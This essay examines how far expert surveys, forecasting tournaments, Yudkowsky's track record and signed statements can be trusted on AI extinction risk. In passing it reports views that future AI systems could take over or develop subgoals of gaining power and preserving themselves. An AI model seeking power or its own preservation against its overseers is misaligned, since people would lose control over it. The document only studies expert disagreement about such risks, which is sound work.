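Self-selection can produce a large gap between groups' estimates even if nobody learns anything that changes their own. If 100 of 1,000 machine-learning students put the risk at 30% and the other 900 put it at 3%, the average is 5.7%. If 30 of the more worried students and nine of the others then go into safety research, the average among those 39 is about 24%, roughly what Clarke and colleagues found.

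A contributor to the discussion of *four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* on the Effective Altruism Forum compared polls of researchers who work on long-term AI with polls of specialists in a single branch of philosophy. The philosophy of religion shows why this comparison is unflattering. In a 2009 survey of professional philosophers, about 70% of specialists in the field accepted or leaned towards belief in God, compared with about 15% of all philosophers. The specialists know the arguments for God's existence far better than their colleagues do, but few of those colleagues have converted as a result, because they assume that religious people are more likely to enter the field.

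Selection also affects groups other than safety researchers. Someone who thinks advanced AI will probably kill everyone has a good reason not to take a job building it, and someone who thinks AGI is impossible is unlikely to travel to Oxford for a conference on it. Academics and industry staff are people who were not worried enough to do something else. Nobody has shown that their views are the neutral starting point, so we can't assume that only the safety researchers' views need explaining.

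Some individual histories fit the idea that arguments change minds. Yudkowsky entered the field because he wanted to build AI, which he expected to be friendly, and he changed his mind later. Hinton and Bengio spent decades developing neural networks before they began to warn about extinction, so an earlier fear can't explain their careers. But people remember these cases partly because such conversions are striking, and a researcher who read the same arguments and was not persuaded would not have made the news.

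The disagreement also predates any organised field of AI safety that worried people could have joined. Müller and Bostrom cite a 1972 poll in which the British AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed 67 computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. About half of those who answered a question on an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines called the risk negligible, and most of the others called it substantial. Bostrom was born the following year, and neither he nor Yudkowsky could have influenced the answers.

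In the AI Impacts surveys, people who had thought a good deal about AI's effects on society answered much like everyone else. This weakens both explanations a little, since the difference should be bigger if the arguments were overwhelming or if interest in the subject came almost entirely from fear. But a good deal of thought can mean anything from a few evenings' reading to a career, so the result may not apply to full-time safety researchers.

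A third possibility combines the two. A mildly concerned student might join a safety group, make friends there, and come to share their estimates without examining every step of the reasoning behind them. She wasn't simply selected for her views, since they changed after she joined. But they changed partly because of her friends' influence, which is weaker evidence for her new opinion than a good argument would be.

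### Designs that could separate the explanations

A one-time survey can't distinguish between these, because it samples people after they have chosen their work. Field came closest to a suitable test by including an experiment. His respondents rated nine statements, read a short, randomly assigned text, and then rated the statements again. Three of the four texts were warnings, by Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, a *WIRED* article about blocking malicious uses of AI, mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk.

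People became slightly more concerned after reading, but Field found no statistically significant effect, and the four texts had similar results. He takes this as a sign that AI experts have settled worldviews that are hard to shift. It is at least as likely that the experiment was too small to detect a modest effect, since only 87 people reached the last part, about 22 for each text. The texts also took less than five minutes to read, so the result is weak evidence of what a year of study would do.

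A better experiment would recruit several hundred machine-learning students who have not yet chosen a speciality and randomly assign them to one of two term-long courses. One course would cover the arguments about existential risk and the best objections to them, and the other would cover an unrelated topic. Researchers would ask all the students to estimate the probability of an existential catastrophe before the course, just after it and a year later. Because the assignment would be random, prior worry could not explain a difference between the groups.

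Training programmes could provide another test with little extra effort. MATS, which pairs new alignment researchers with mentors, has many more applicants than places. If it chose by lottery among applicants it considered about equally good, both the winners and the losers would be people who had wanted to work on alignment. Any difference that developed between the two groups' risk estimates over the following years would show the combined effect of the training and the company of other alignment researchers. To separate those effects, some winners would have to study the same material on their own.

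A simpler study would follow students for ten years without assigning them to anything. Selection would explain most of the gap if the students who later became safety researchers were already more worried than their classmates at the start, by about as much as at the end, but not if the gap appeared only during the study.

None of these studies would show that the arguments are sound. A one-sided course can persuade people of something false. But if well-informed students reliably grew more worried after reading the best critics alongside Bostrom and Yudkowsky, it would be harder to dismiss the safety researchers' opinion as a product of who chooses to work in the field.

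### The comparison with climate science

People who want the public to trust AI safety researchers sometimes point to climate science, where agreement increases with expertise. *Examining the Scientific Consensus on Climate Change* (Doran and Zimmerman, 2009) surveyed 3,146 earth scientists and found that 82% said human activity contributes significantly to changing global temperatures. The figure was 47% among economic geologists and 97% (75 of 77) among climate scientists who published more than half of their recent papers on climate change.

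Anderegg and colleagues (2010) reached a similar result in *Expert Credibility in Climate Change* without a questionnaire. They sorted 1,372 climate researchers by whether they had publicly accepted or rejected the main conclusions about human-caused warming, and ranked them by how many climate papers they had published. Of those who had published the most, 97–98% accepted the conclusions, and the researchers who rejected them had published much less on average.

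Critics say that AI safety research attracts people who already fear AI, and climate science may well attract people who already fear global warming. But climate scientists have evidence that doesn't depend on who chose the career. Physicists measured how carbon dioxide absorbs heat in the nineteenth century. Satellites and weather stations, run by different teams in different countries, record the warming, and the upper atmosphere has cooled while the lower atmosphere warmed, as theory predicts if greenhouse gases are the cause. Some scientists employed by oil companies checked these results themselves. No comparable observations bear directly on how likely a future AI system is to cause extinction.

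Both sides in the climate argument could also accept roughly the same measure of expertise. Someone who has published 100 papers on climate change probably knows more about its causes than someone who has published two, whatever either of them concluded. In AI, whether experts seem more or less concerned than others depends on how one measures expertise. The 100 most-cited authors gave lower probabilities than the people at AGI conferences, which suggests that eminent researchers are less concerned. Yet AI Impacts found almost no difference between highly cited researchers and others in 2023. In the same survey, researchers with long experience were somewhat less concerned. People who specialise in the risk tend to be more concerned.

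Doran and Zimmerman's rule would not settle the question either. Applied to AI risk, it would select people who publish more than half of their papers on the subject. Bostrom and many safety researchers might qualify, but LeCun and nearly everyone on AI Impacts' list would not. Critics would reasonably object that people who think a risk is imaginary seldom write most of their papers about it. This objection is weaker for the climate rule, which counted papers on topics such as clouds and ocean currents that a scientist who doubted human-caused warming could still have spent a career studying.

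The questions also differ in kind. Doran and Zimmerman asked about the cause of something already happening. Climate scientists would probably agree much less on the probability that warming will end civilisation, since that depends on politics, farming and war as well as the atmosphere, and few of them have studied all of those.

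## Forecasting records as a test of expertise

A record of past forecasts is more direct evidence than degrees, jobs or publications that someone can judge where AI is heading. It also lets readers compare a philosopher and a machine-learning professor by the same measure, without first settling which of them is an AI researcher.

A common measure of forecasting accuracy is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who gave 80% to an event that happened scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. Someone who gave it 30% scores 0.49, which is worse. One good score may be luck, but luck matters less over a hundred questions. The psychologist Philip Tetlock used Brier scores to find "superforecasters", people who predict political and economic events unusually well year after year.

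Scoring works poorly for forecasts of extinction. If AI kills everyone, nobody will be left to score them. If humanity survives to 2100, a person who put the risk at 3% will score 0.0009 and a person who put it at 0.38% will score about 0.00001. Both scores are excellent, and survival is only 1.03 times as likely on the second view as on the first, so it couldn't settle the argument between them. Survival would count heavily against somebody who had been 99% sure of extinction by that date, because it is 97 times as likely on the 3% view. It could therefore discredit near-certainty like Yudkowsky's, if he attached a date to it.

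People can score shorter-term forecasts about AI and hope that whoever does well on those also does well on long-term ones. The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, has tested whether this is true.

### The tournament of 2022

From June to October 2022 the institute ran a tournament for 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on various threats to humanity. To find the experts, it contacted organisations working on existential risk, university departments and company laboratories, and advertised on blogs and Twitter. Two analysts judged the applicants by their publications and work history, and a third person settled disagreements. They classed 32 people as AI experts and another 15 as "general" experts on long-run risks.

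This definition is much looser than AI Impacts' list of six venues, and a conceptual writer could have met it. It also included people who already cared about the subject. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to a reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* that quotes the full report. Attending one meetup is weak evidence of belonging to a movement, and the 42% figure covers the nuclear and climate experts too. But 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working directly on existential risk, which is true of very few people who write conference papers.

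Rose Hadshar, in a summary written with the institute, gives these median forecasts:

| Forecast | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| AI causes extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI causes a catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI causes a catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |

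"Extinction" meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left alive, and "catastrophe" meant that more than 10% of people died within five years. The 3%, which comes from only 29 people, isn't directly comparable with AI Impacts' medians of 5% and 10%, because neither definition covers a world in which everyone survives under the permanent control of machines.

A survey after the tournament suggests the two groups disagreed partly about timing. Among respondents, the experts' median for extinction by 2100 was about nine times the superforecasters' (2% against 0.225%). The institute then asked them to assume that AGI would exist by 2070 and estimate the risk by 2200. The superforecasters' median rose to 3% and the experts' to 7%, a little over twice as high. Many superforecasters apparently thought the danger was further off, but were less confident that it would never come.

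Both groups also gave AI the largest share when the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent existential catastrophes.

### Why few people changed their minds

The institute paid participants for persuading each other, and they argued for four months. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views. They suggest that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely the longer it would be before events could prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

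Some participants gave more mundane explanations. One recalled that team-mates were mostly anonymous usernames, that their notes were often hasty, and that feedback could take more than a week, by which time the participant had forgotten the question. Another said that people were tired after months of work by the time the experts and superforecasters met. So the tournament is weak evidence that a good conversation between the two sides would fail.

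The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023 with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives the median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 as 20% for the worried group and 0.12% for the sceptics, a more than 160-fold difference.

The tournament also tried to score forecasts that nobody can check for decades. It paid participants for predicting what the other participants would say, on the theory that people who are good at this are also good at predicting events. By that standard the sceptics did better. The five AI experts with the best scores had a median estimate of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for all the AI experts.

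Five people are very few, and the theory has a more serious problem. Hadshar notes that the superforecasters owed their lead to predicting other superforecasters, while both groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Superforecasters are a small social group who have spent years discussing forecasts with each other, so their success at predicting each other's views doesn't show that they know about AI.

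### How the short-term forecasts turned out

By 2025 the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the average probability that each group had given to what actually happened on four measures of AI progress:

| What happened | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
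| Score reached on MMLU (questions on many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both the experts and the superforecasters underestimated the pace of progress, the superforecasters by more. On the Olympiad question, the experts gave the true outcome nearly four times as much probability as the superforecasters did, but both groups thought it very unlikely.

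The AI experts' better forecasts may not reflect expertise, because the climate experts did worse than the superforecasters on questions about climate technology. The climate experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50, and it cost $7.50. They also overestimated carbon capture by more than the superforecasters did. Specialists in both fields were more optimistic about technology than the superforecasters, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen. The AI experts may have understood neural networks better, or they may have been as enthusiastic as the climate experts and lucky that their field advanced quickly.

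Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The institute also found no significant correlation between people's short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk. The tournament's accuracy records therefore don't help readers decide whose estimates of extinction risk to trust.

This is an early result, though. The questions covered only about three years, and many were not about AI. The next large group will have answers in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, so the organisers evidently thought a philosopher could judge whether AI researchers had reached their goal. Superforecasters put the probability that he will at 1%, and experts put it at 9%.

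### The expert panel of 2026

Since the summer of 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which questions AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters, alongside members of the public. This is another loose definition of an expert, but narrowing it to computer scientists seems to make little difference to forecasts of AI progress. Its *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports no systematic differences between the beliefs of computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals.

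People who run AI companies are an exception. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) say in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fall far short of these leaders' warnings of imminent superintelligence.

In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a catastrophe directly caused by AI, again defined as the death of more than 10% of people within five years. Insider.gr's summary of a September 2026 Bloomberg article gives the overall medians. The institute's report, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), gives the experts' medians for a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

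| Median probability of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Superforecasters | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |
| Experts, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The definition of a catastrophe is almost the same as in 2022, so the two sets of medians for 2100 are worth comparing. The superforecasters' median barely changed, from 2.13% to 2.4%, but the experts' fell from 12% to 5%. The experts' median probably fell because different kinds of experts were asked. Some of the AI experts in 2022 came from organisations that work on existential risk, while the 2026 panel includes economists and policy researchers from outside those organisations. It would be surprising if AI experts had become less worried over those four years, since AI advanced much faster than they had expected. Nobody has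 tested this explanation by asking both groups the same question at the same time.

The superforecasters gave a 70% chance that by 2050 AI would cause a smaller disaster, one that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The experts gave 62%. The two groups disagreed more about whether such a disaster could grow until it killed hundreds of millions. Some panelists expected early accidents to lead to protective rules before that could happen, which is close to what Carlsmith says about warning signs.

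The panel expected AGI to be fairly far off. In April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happened, the experts' median date was around 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. The institute defined AGI strictly. A system on sale has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost of human labour.

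These are forecasts of what the panel will think, which can differ from forecasts of what AI will do. A reader of the launch post for *Introducing LEAP* had noticed a similar confusion in an earlier question. Panelists had predicted what share of the panel would choose each scenario, but the institute reported their answers as probabilities.

### Forecasts that were too slow

AI systems nearly exceeded one of the panel's year-end forecasts before the survey had closed. The forecast concerned an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, of the longest software tasks a system completes 80% of the time. Task length is the time a skilled person needs. On 20 April 2026 the record was 1.5 hours, and the experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026)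 reports that on 8 May METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos.

Researchers who publish in machine learning have also had trouble forecasting AI. AI Impacts has surveyed them on when there will be an even chance that high-level machine intelligence exists. Their combined answer was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. Well-calibrated forecasters should move their dates later about as often as earlier. Three revisions are too few to prove a bias, but these researchers seem to have adjusted late to progress in their own field.

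AI researchers also sometimes predict change too soon. In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals were still training radiologists a decade later. Hinton was predicting how fast a profession would change, which he had no special knowledge of, whereas most of the forecasts that proved too slow were about scores on tests.

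Estimates of the risk depend partly on how fast AI is expected to progress. The panel put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 5% overall, 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. If the experts are underestimating the speed of progress, as they usually have, their own answers imply that 5% is too low. How much too low depends on how close the world comes to the rapid scenario, which would require a great deal of progress by 2030.

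### Yudkowsky's predictions

Ben Garfinkel, who worked on AI governance at Oxford, examined Yudkowsky's record in a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He observed that people were giving Yudkowsky's estimates extra weight because Yudkowsky had probably thought about AI risk for longer than anyone else and had developed many of the first arguments. Garfinkel offered some of Yudkowsky's older predictions as a counterpoint.

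In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky expected advanced nanotechnology (machines that build things molecule by molecule) to arrive by 2010 and probably wipe out humanity. In 2001 he thought his own small team might create an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. Later that decade he was confident that AI would advance in a sudden leap inside a single project. Garfinkel cited these forecasts, and also argued that Yudkowsky had treated the early arguments for AI risk as nearly decisive and had relied too heavily on theorems about what rational agents must be like. He concluded that people should give Yudkowsky's risk estimates no more weight than those of other established alignment researchers.

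Critics objected that Garfinkel had picked the failures. He had called the examples cherry-picked himself, and he later explained that he had formed a poor impression of Yudkowsky's forecasts while reading old papers and mailing lists, and had written down the cases that came to mind first. He regretted not saying this at the start. He also conceded that his conclusion needed more argument, and that he might drop the example about rational agents after readers offered a kinder interpretation. The list shows that Yudkowsky has been badly wrong several times, but it can't show how often his predictions fail because it omits the ones that came true.

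Garfinkel stood by his criticism of Yudkowsky's nanotechnology prediction. He answered the complaint that he was holding a silly youthful essay against a grown man by saying that very few people that age conclude that a new technology will soon kill everyone, start an organisation and devote years to preventing it. The prediction also closely resembles the one Yudkowsky makes about AI today, which makes it more relevant than most things people believe at 20, although a person can learn from such a mistake.

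An alignment researcher made a different objection in the comments. He argued that people with clean records mostly have them because they never made a big claim, and that anyone who breaks new ground will have a mixed record. He thought readers should look to a thinker like Yudkowsky for ideas worth taking seriously, and correct for his overconfidence when he gives a probability. Garfinkel largely accepted that Yudkowsky was unusually original, but said this was a separate question from how far to trust his probabilities.

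Estimates of extinction risk from AI affect decisions. Suppose a charity can reduce the chance of a pandemic that would end humanity. If AI is 50% likely to end humanity anyway, the charity's work is worth half as much as it would be without that danger. At 99.99%, the work is worth a ten-thousandth as much, and the charity should probably close. Nobody should close a charity on the word of a forecaster with Yudkowsky's record, though his arguments deserve a careful reading.

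His record also has successes that Garfinkel's list leaves out. Before the 2022 tournament, Yudkowsky put the chance that an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025 at more than 16%, and Christiano put it at less than 8%. On much the same question, the tournament's AI experts later said 8.6% and its superforecasters 2.3%. AI did reach gold in 2025, so Yudkowsky's estimate was the closest, although he too had thought it unlikely. One result like this is no more representative than three bad ones. A fair test would collect every dated prediction in a fixed body of his writing before checking any of them, and then do the same for his critics.

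### The debate with Hanson

Yudkowsky's best-documented forecasts come from a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson on their shared blog. Yudkowsky's central idea was that each improvement an AI made to its own design would make the next one easier, so a single system might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it within weeks or even hours. Whoever built it would then be far ahead of the rest of the world.

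Hanson replied that, in economic history, innovations have mostly been small, have come from many places, and have spread through trade and imitation before any one inventor could get far ahead of everyone else. He expected AI to need a lot of knowledge and many separate tools, which competing firms would build and sell to each other. He also thought that people might copy human brains into computers before they could design an intelligence from scratch.

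| Point in dispute | Yudkowsky | Hanson | AI systems up to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who leads | One project, perhaps a small one | Many firms, fairly close together | Closer to Hanson: several large companies compete |
| What it takes | A few deep insights and modest computing power | A great deal of knowledge and many small improvements | Mixed: simple general methods, with enormous amounts of data and computing power |
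| What kind of system | A designed and general intelligence | Many specialised tools, or copied brains | Closer to Yudkowsky: one model handles many kinds of task, and nobody has copied a human brain |
| How fast it improves itself | Weeks or less | Much more gradually | Undecided |

Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky foresaw large neural networks trained on text from the internet. Hanson had praised Cyc, a project whose staff typed in common-sense facts by hand, but language models later learned such facts without anyone entering them. Yudkowsky had pictured a few people building AI with the right theory, but the companies that succeeded spent billions of dollars on equipment and admit that they don't fully understand the result.

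In 2017 Yudkowsky claimed some support from AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself and within three days surpassed the version that had beaten a human champion. Hanson replied that success at one game is weak evidence of general ability. Both claims were reasonable, which makes the debate hard to use as a test. On the points that events have settled, Hanson did at least as well as Yudkowsky. But events have not yet settled the point that matters most for extinction, which is what happens once AI systems do most of the work of improving AI. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) still lists self-improvement among the feared routes to disaster. Garfinkel made the narrower criticism that the arguments for a sudden leap had large gaps in 2008, so Yudkowsky's confidence was unjustified at the time, whatever happens later.

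### Whether anyone has special knowledge of the odds

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think it is a mistake to search for the right forecaster. They argued in 2024, and again in September 2026, that none of the good ways to estimate a probability is available for AI risk. An insurer can use records of millions of drivers to estimate the chance of a car crash, and an astronomer can use a tested theory of how asteroids move to estimate the chance that one will hit the Earth. Nobody has records of other civilisations that built superintelligence, or a tested theory of what it would do. People who give a number are relying on personal judgement, and no one has been able to check whether their judgement on such matters is any good.

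Superforecasters provide the most serious reason to doubt this. The wars and elections they predict are also unique events, with no table of frequencies or reliable theory behind them, yet some people consistently predict them better than others. So judgement can be informative even where Narayanan and Kapoor's two better methods fail. Governments also have to act on somebody's guess, as Grace says. A minister who refuses to consider any estimate and so does nothing is acting as if the risk were close to zero.

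But the evidence that superforecasters have skill comes from hundreds of predictions that psychologists could check within a year or two. Forecasts of extinction from AI can't be checked this way, and the 2022 tournament found no link between short-term accuracy and any view of the long term. The reply therefore shows that judgements about AI can be worth hearing, particularly about the next few years, but it gives no reason to think that anyone can tell a 1% chance of extinction from a 10% chance. Narayanan and Kapoor also answer the point about governments, which they say should prefer policies that would do some good whether the risk is large or negligible.

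This kind of argument applies to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, but it applies equally to Hinton and to the machine-learning authors behind AI Impacts' median of 10%, who have no records or theory of extinction either. It also applies to LeCun's 0% and to the superforecasters' 0.38%, which looks more precise than it is. People often use it against Bostrom and Yudkowsky alone, as though philosophers were guessing and scientists were not. Carlsmith's 5% at least comes with six premises that a reader can dispute one at a time.

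Machine-learning researchers have special knowledge of how present systems behave and which training methods work, and their views on those subjects should carry weight. Yet they have often underestimated how quickly AI test scores would rise, even though they know the subject well and can check their forecasts within a few years. They have had no comparable results against which to correct their forecasts about extinction.

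## Signed statements and official expert panels

Since 2023, well over a thousand people who work on AI have signed public statements about its dangers. Unlike a survey answer or a forecast, a signature shows that a particular person, whose work anyone can look up, publicly endorsed a particular statement.

A list of signatures can't establish an expert consensus, because it doesn't show what share of the field agrees. If 400 of the roughly 21,800 authors on AI Impacts' 2023 list signed a statement, the other 98% would include people who disagreed, people who agreed but never sign petitions, and people who hadn't heard of it. The Discovery Institute, which promotes intelligent design, has collected more than 1,000 signatures from scientists who doubt Darwinian evolution, though biologists overwhelmingly accept it. A list can still disprove the claim that no qualified person holds a view.

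### The 2023 Statement on AI Risk

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* for people to sign. The signatories agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a "global priority", as should reducing the risks of pandemics and nuclear war.

The sentence contains no probability, date or mechanism. Somebody who puts the risk at 1% could sign it, since a 1% chance of killing 8.3 billion people amounts to 83 million expected deaths. Yudkowsky, who thinks extinction nearly certain, signed it too. One commenter on the LessWrong post *Statement on AI Extinction* explained that the more a statement contains, the more likely it is that someone the organisers want will object. Another commenter reported that the security expert Bruce Schneier had partly retracted his support because he had been thinking of the comparison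 with pandemics and nuclear war, not of the word "extinction". Atoosa Kasirzadeh also signed, and later argued with Gyevnar that it is a mistake to equate AI safety with existential risk. These positions are compatible, but they show that a signatory may agree with Yudkowsky on very little.

The Center sorted the signatories into "AI Scientists", including Christiano, Hubinger and Omohundro, and "Other Notable Figures", including Yudkowsky, Soares, Grace, Carlsmith, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and the musician Grimes. The Center shares Yudkowsky's concern and had good reason to want a long list of scientists, so its decision not to count him as one is significant evidence that he isn't one. Its labels are rough, though. It counted a director of marketing science at Meta as an AI scientist, but not the chair of computer science at Stanford.

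Bostrom is not among the hundreds of names the site displayed in October 2024. A LessWrong commenter noticed in 2023 that he was missing from the list, which included Toby Ord, a colleague at his institute. Those who replied only guessed at the reason.

Removing signatories without a machine-learning record would exclude Yudkowsky, the philosophers, the politicians and some of the AI scientists, such as Robert Kowalski, who is known for programming with formal logic. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) mentions three winners of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize. Martin Hellman, a cryptographer, would be excluded, but Hinton and Bengio would remain. So would Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote a standard textbook on deep learning; Andrew Barto, who co-wrote the one on reinforcement learning; David Silver, who led the work on the Go program AlphaGo;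 and Ilya Sutskever, who worked on every version of GPT up to then. All six would still remain if we also removed safety specialists such as Christiano and Hubinger.

That is enough to show that leading machine-learning researchers take the risk seriously. The press release credits the signatories with "establishing" extinction from AI as one of the world's most important problems, but signatures cannot establish this. The Center noted that nobody from Meta's leadership had signed, and a LessWrong commenter thought the most important absentee was Andrew Ng, who has taught machine learning to a great many people through his courses.

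### Hinton and Bengio change their minds

Hinton announced in early May 2023 that he was leaving Google. Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that Hinton, who was 75, gave two reasons, his age and a change of mind about how digital intelligence compares with human intelligence. "I have suddenly switched my views," he said in an interview that Fortune (2023) quotes. He now thought AI systems were close to human intelligence and would go far beyond it.

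In the Spectator's *Geoffrey Hinton, the ‘godfather of AI,’ on the dangers that lie ahead*, Hinton explains why his view of AI risk changed. He had worried before about autonomous weapons and propaganda, but had "always kind of ignored the existential threat". Then Google's language model PaLM shocked him by explaining why a joke was funny. He concluded that such AI might simply be a better form of intelligence than human intelligence and, if so, would replace people.

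Bengio changed his mind at about the same time. In the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, he came to think that human-level AI might be years rather than decades away. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and in May he signed the Center's statement.

Toronto Life's *Rage Against the Machine* claims that few AI experts had paid serious attention to the danger before Hinton spoke out. That is an exaggeration. Russell had defended the concern in public with Dafoe in 2016, and AI Impacts' surveys had found it among published researchers since the same year. The objection that only philosophers worry was already false, but most people outside the field had no way of knowing that. After May 2023 anyone who made it had to explain away two of the three men who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning.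 (The third was LeCun, who disagrees with them.)

### Whether their agreement is independent

If Hinton and Bengio were only repeating what Bostrom and Yudkowsky had written, their agreement would add little evidence. Goldman's *Experts* (2001) gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Because they would agree with him whether he was right or wrong, their agreement is no reason to trust him more.

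Goldman expresses this with a ratio. Suppose one expert already believes a claim, and a second then agrees. The second expert's agreement multiplies the odds that the claim is true by:

P(second agrees | first believes it, and it is true) / P(second agrees | first believes it, and it is false)

When the two probabilities are equal, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same. This can happen even if the second expert sometimes disagrees. The table shows four cases for a reader who starts at 50% and thinks the first expert is twice as likely to believe the claim if it is true as if it is false. The first expert's opinion alone raises the reader's probability to 67%.

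| Second expert | Agrees if the claim is true | Agrees if it is false | Reader's probability after hearing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always copies the first | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| Copies the first four times out of five | 80% | 80% | 67% |
| Hears the first expert's reasons and checks them | 80% | 50% | 76% |
| Studies the question separately | 60% | 30% | 80% |

So even if Hinton and Bengio got the argument from Bostrom, their agreement could still be further evidence for it, provided they would have been less likely to accept it if it were wrong. Goldman allows for this. A person may listen to someone's reasons, think of new objections, find that they fail, and only then agree.

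Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, thinks Goldman's principle is not true in general and offers a qualified defence of counting experts. Even a loyal follower may provide some evidence if he chose his guru carefully, because careful choosers are more likely to follow someone who is right.

Hinton is not a follower of Yudkowsky. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, he calls Yudkowsky's confidence that AI will wipe people out extreme, and says the same of LeCun's confidence that people will stay in control. Bostrom's argument was not enough to persuade him either. When the two men discussed the subject in 2015, Hinton did not expect general AI before 2070. He was persuaded eight years later by the performance of a model built by people in his own field.

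Hinton's view of what goals such systems would develop is less clearly his own. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, a summary of one of his talks, reports that he expects AI systems to develop subgoals of gaining power and preserving themselves. Omohundro and Bostrom had described this idea, known as instrumental convergence, long before. Hinton may have worked it out for himself, since AI researchers have always built programs that break goals into subgoals, but by 2023 the idea was so widespread that it would be hard to tell.

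Russell came to the subject earlier. The first edition of his textbook with Norvig, published in 1995 when Yudkowsky was a teenager and Bostrom a student, has a section on what would happen if AI researchers succeeded. Russell often credits the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people had better be sure a machine's purpose is the one they really want. But Russell's book on the danger, *Human Compatible* (2019), also draws on Bostrom and Omohundro. Russell himself contributed the model of a robot that is unsure what people want.

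Bengio knew Russell's version of the argument years before he acted on it. When LeCun and Russell argued online about instrumental convergence in 2019, Bengio asked LeCun to respond to one of Russell's points. Like Hinton, he later changed his mind mainly about how soon the machines would arrive.

The three men's agreement therefore adds most support to the claim that machines may soon surpass people, which they could judge from their own work. It adds less to the claim that such machines would seek power, because all three had encountered much the same arguments for it. Goldman observes that people in the same intellectual field usually share influences like this. Shared influences don't always produce agreement, though, since LeCun did his postdoctoral research with Hinton and disagrees with him about the risk.

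### The proposed ban on superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would end only once the public strongly supported the work and a "broad scientific consensus" held that developers could do it safely and keep the result under control.

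By July 2026 the statement had 71,390 signatures, 5,000 of them from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. Members of the public could sign, so the total is not a count of experts. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counts five Nobel laureates among the signatories. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also names the Duchess of Sussex and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. Zvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* cites the organisers' polling, in which 64% agreed with the statement and 5% supported the status quo, but this is evidence of public support rather than scientific consensus.

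The institute did not specify whose agreement would count as a scientific consensus, and that choice could decide whether the ban ever ended. For example, if 95% of 900 general machine learning researchers and 30% of 100 AI safety researchers thought some years from now that superintelligence would be safe, 885 of the 1,000 scientists, or 88.5%, would agree. Most readers would call that a broad consensus. But 70% of the safety researchers, who have studied the danger most closely, would still object, and the ban would stay if only safety researchers counted.

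Both groups might also be the wrong people to ask about part of the question. Whether developers could control a superintelligence depends on security and government behavior as well as machine learning, as in Carlsmith's argument.

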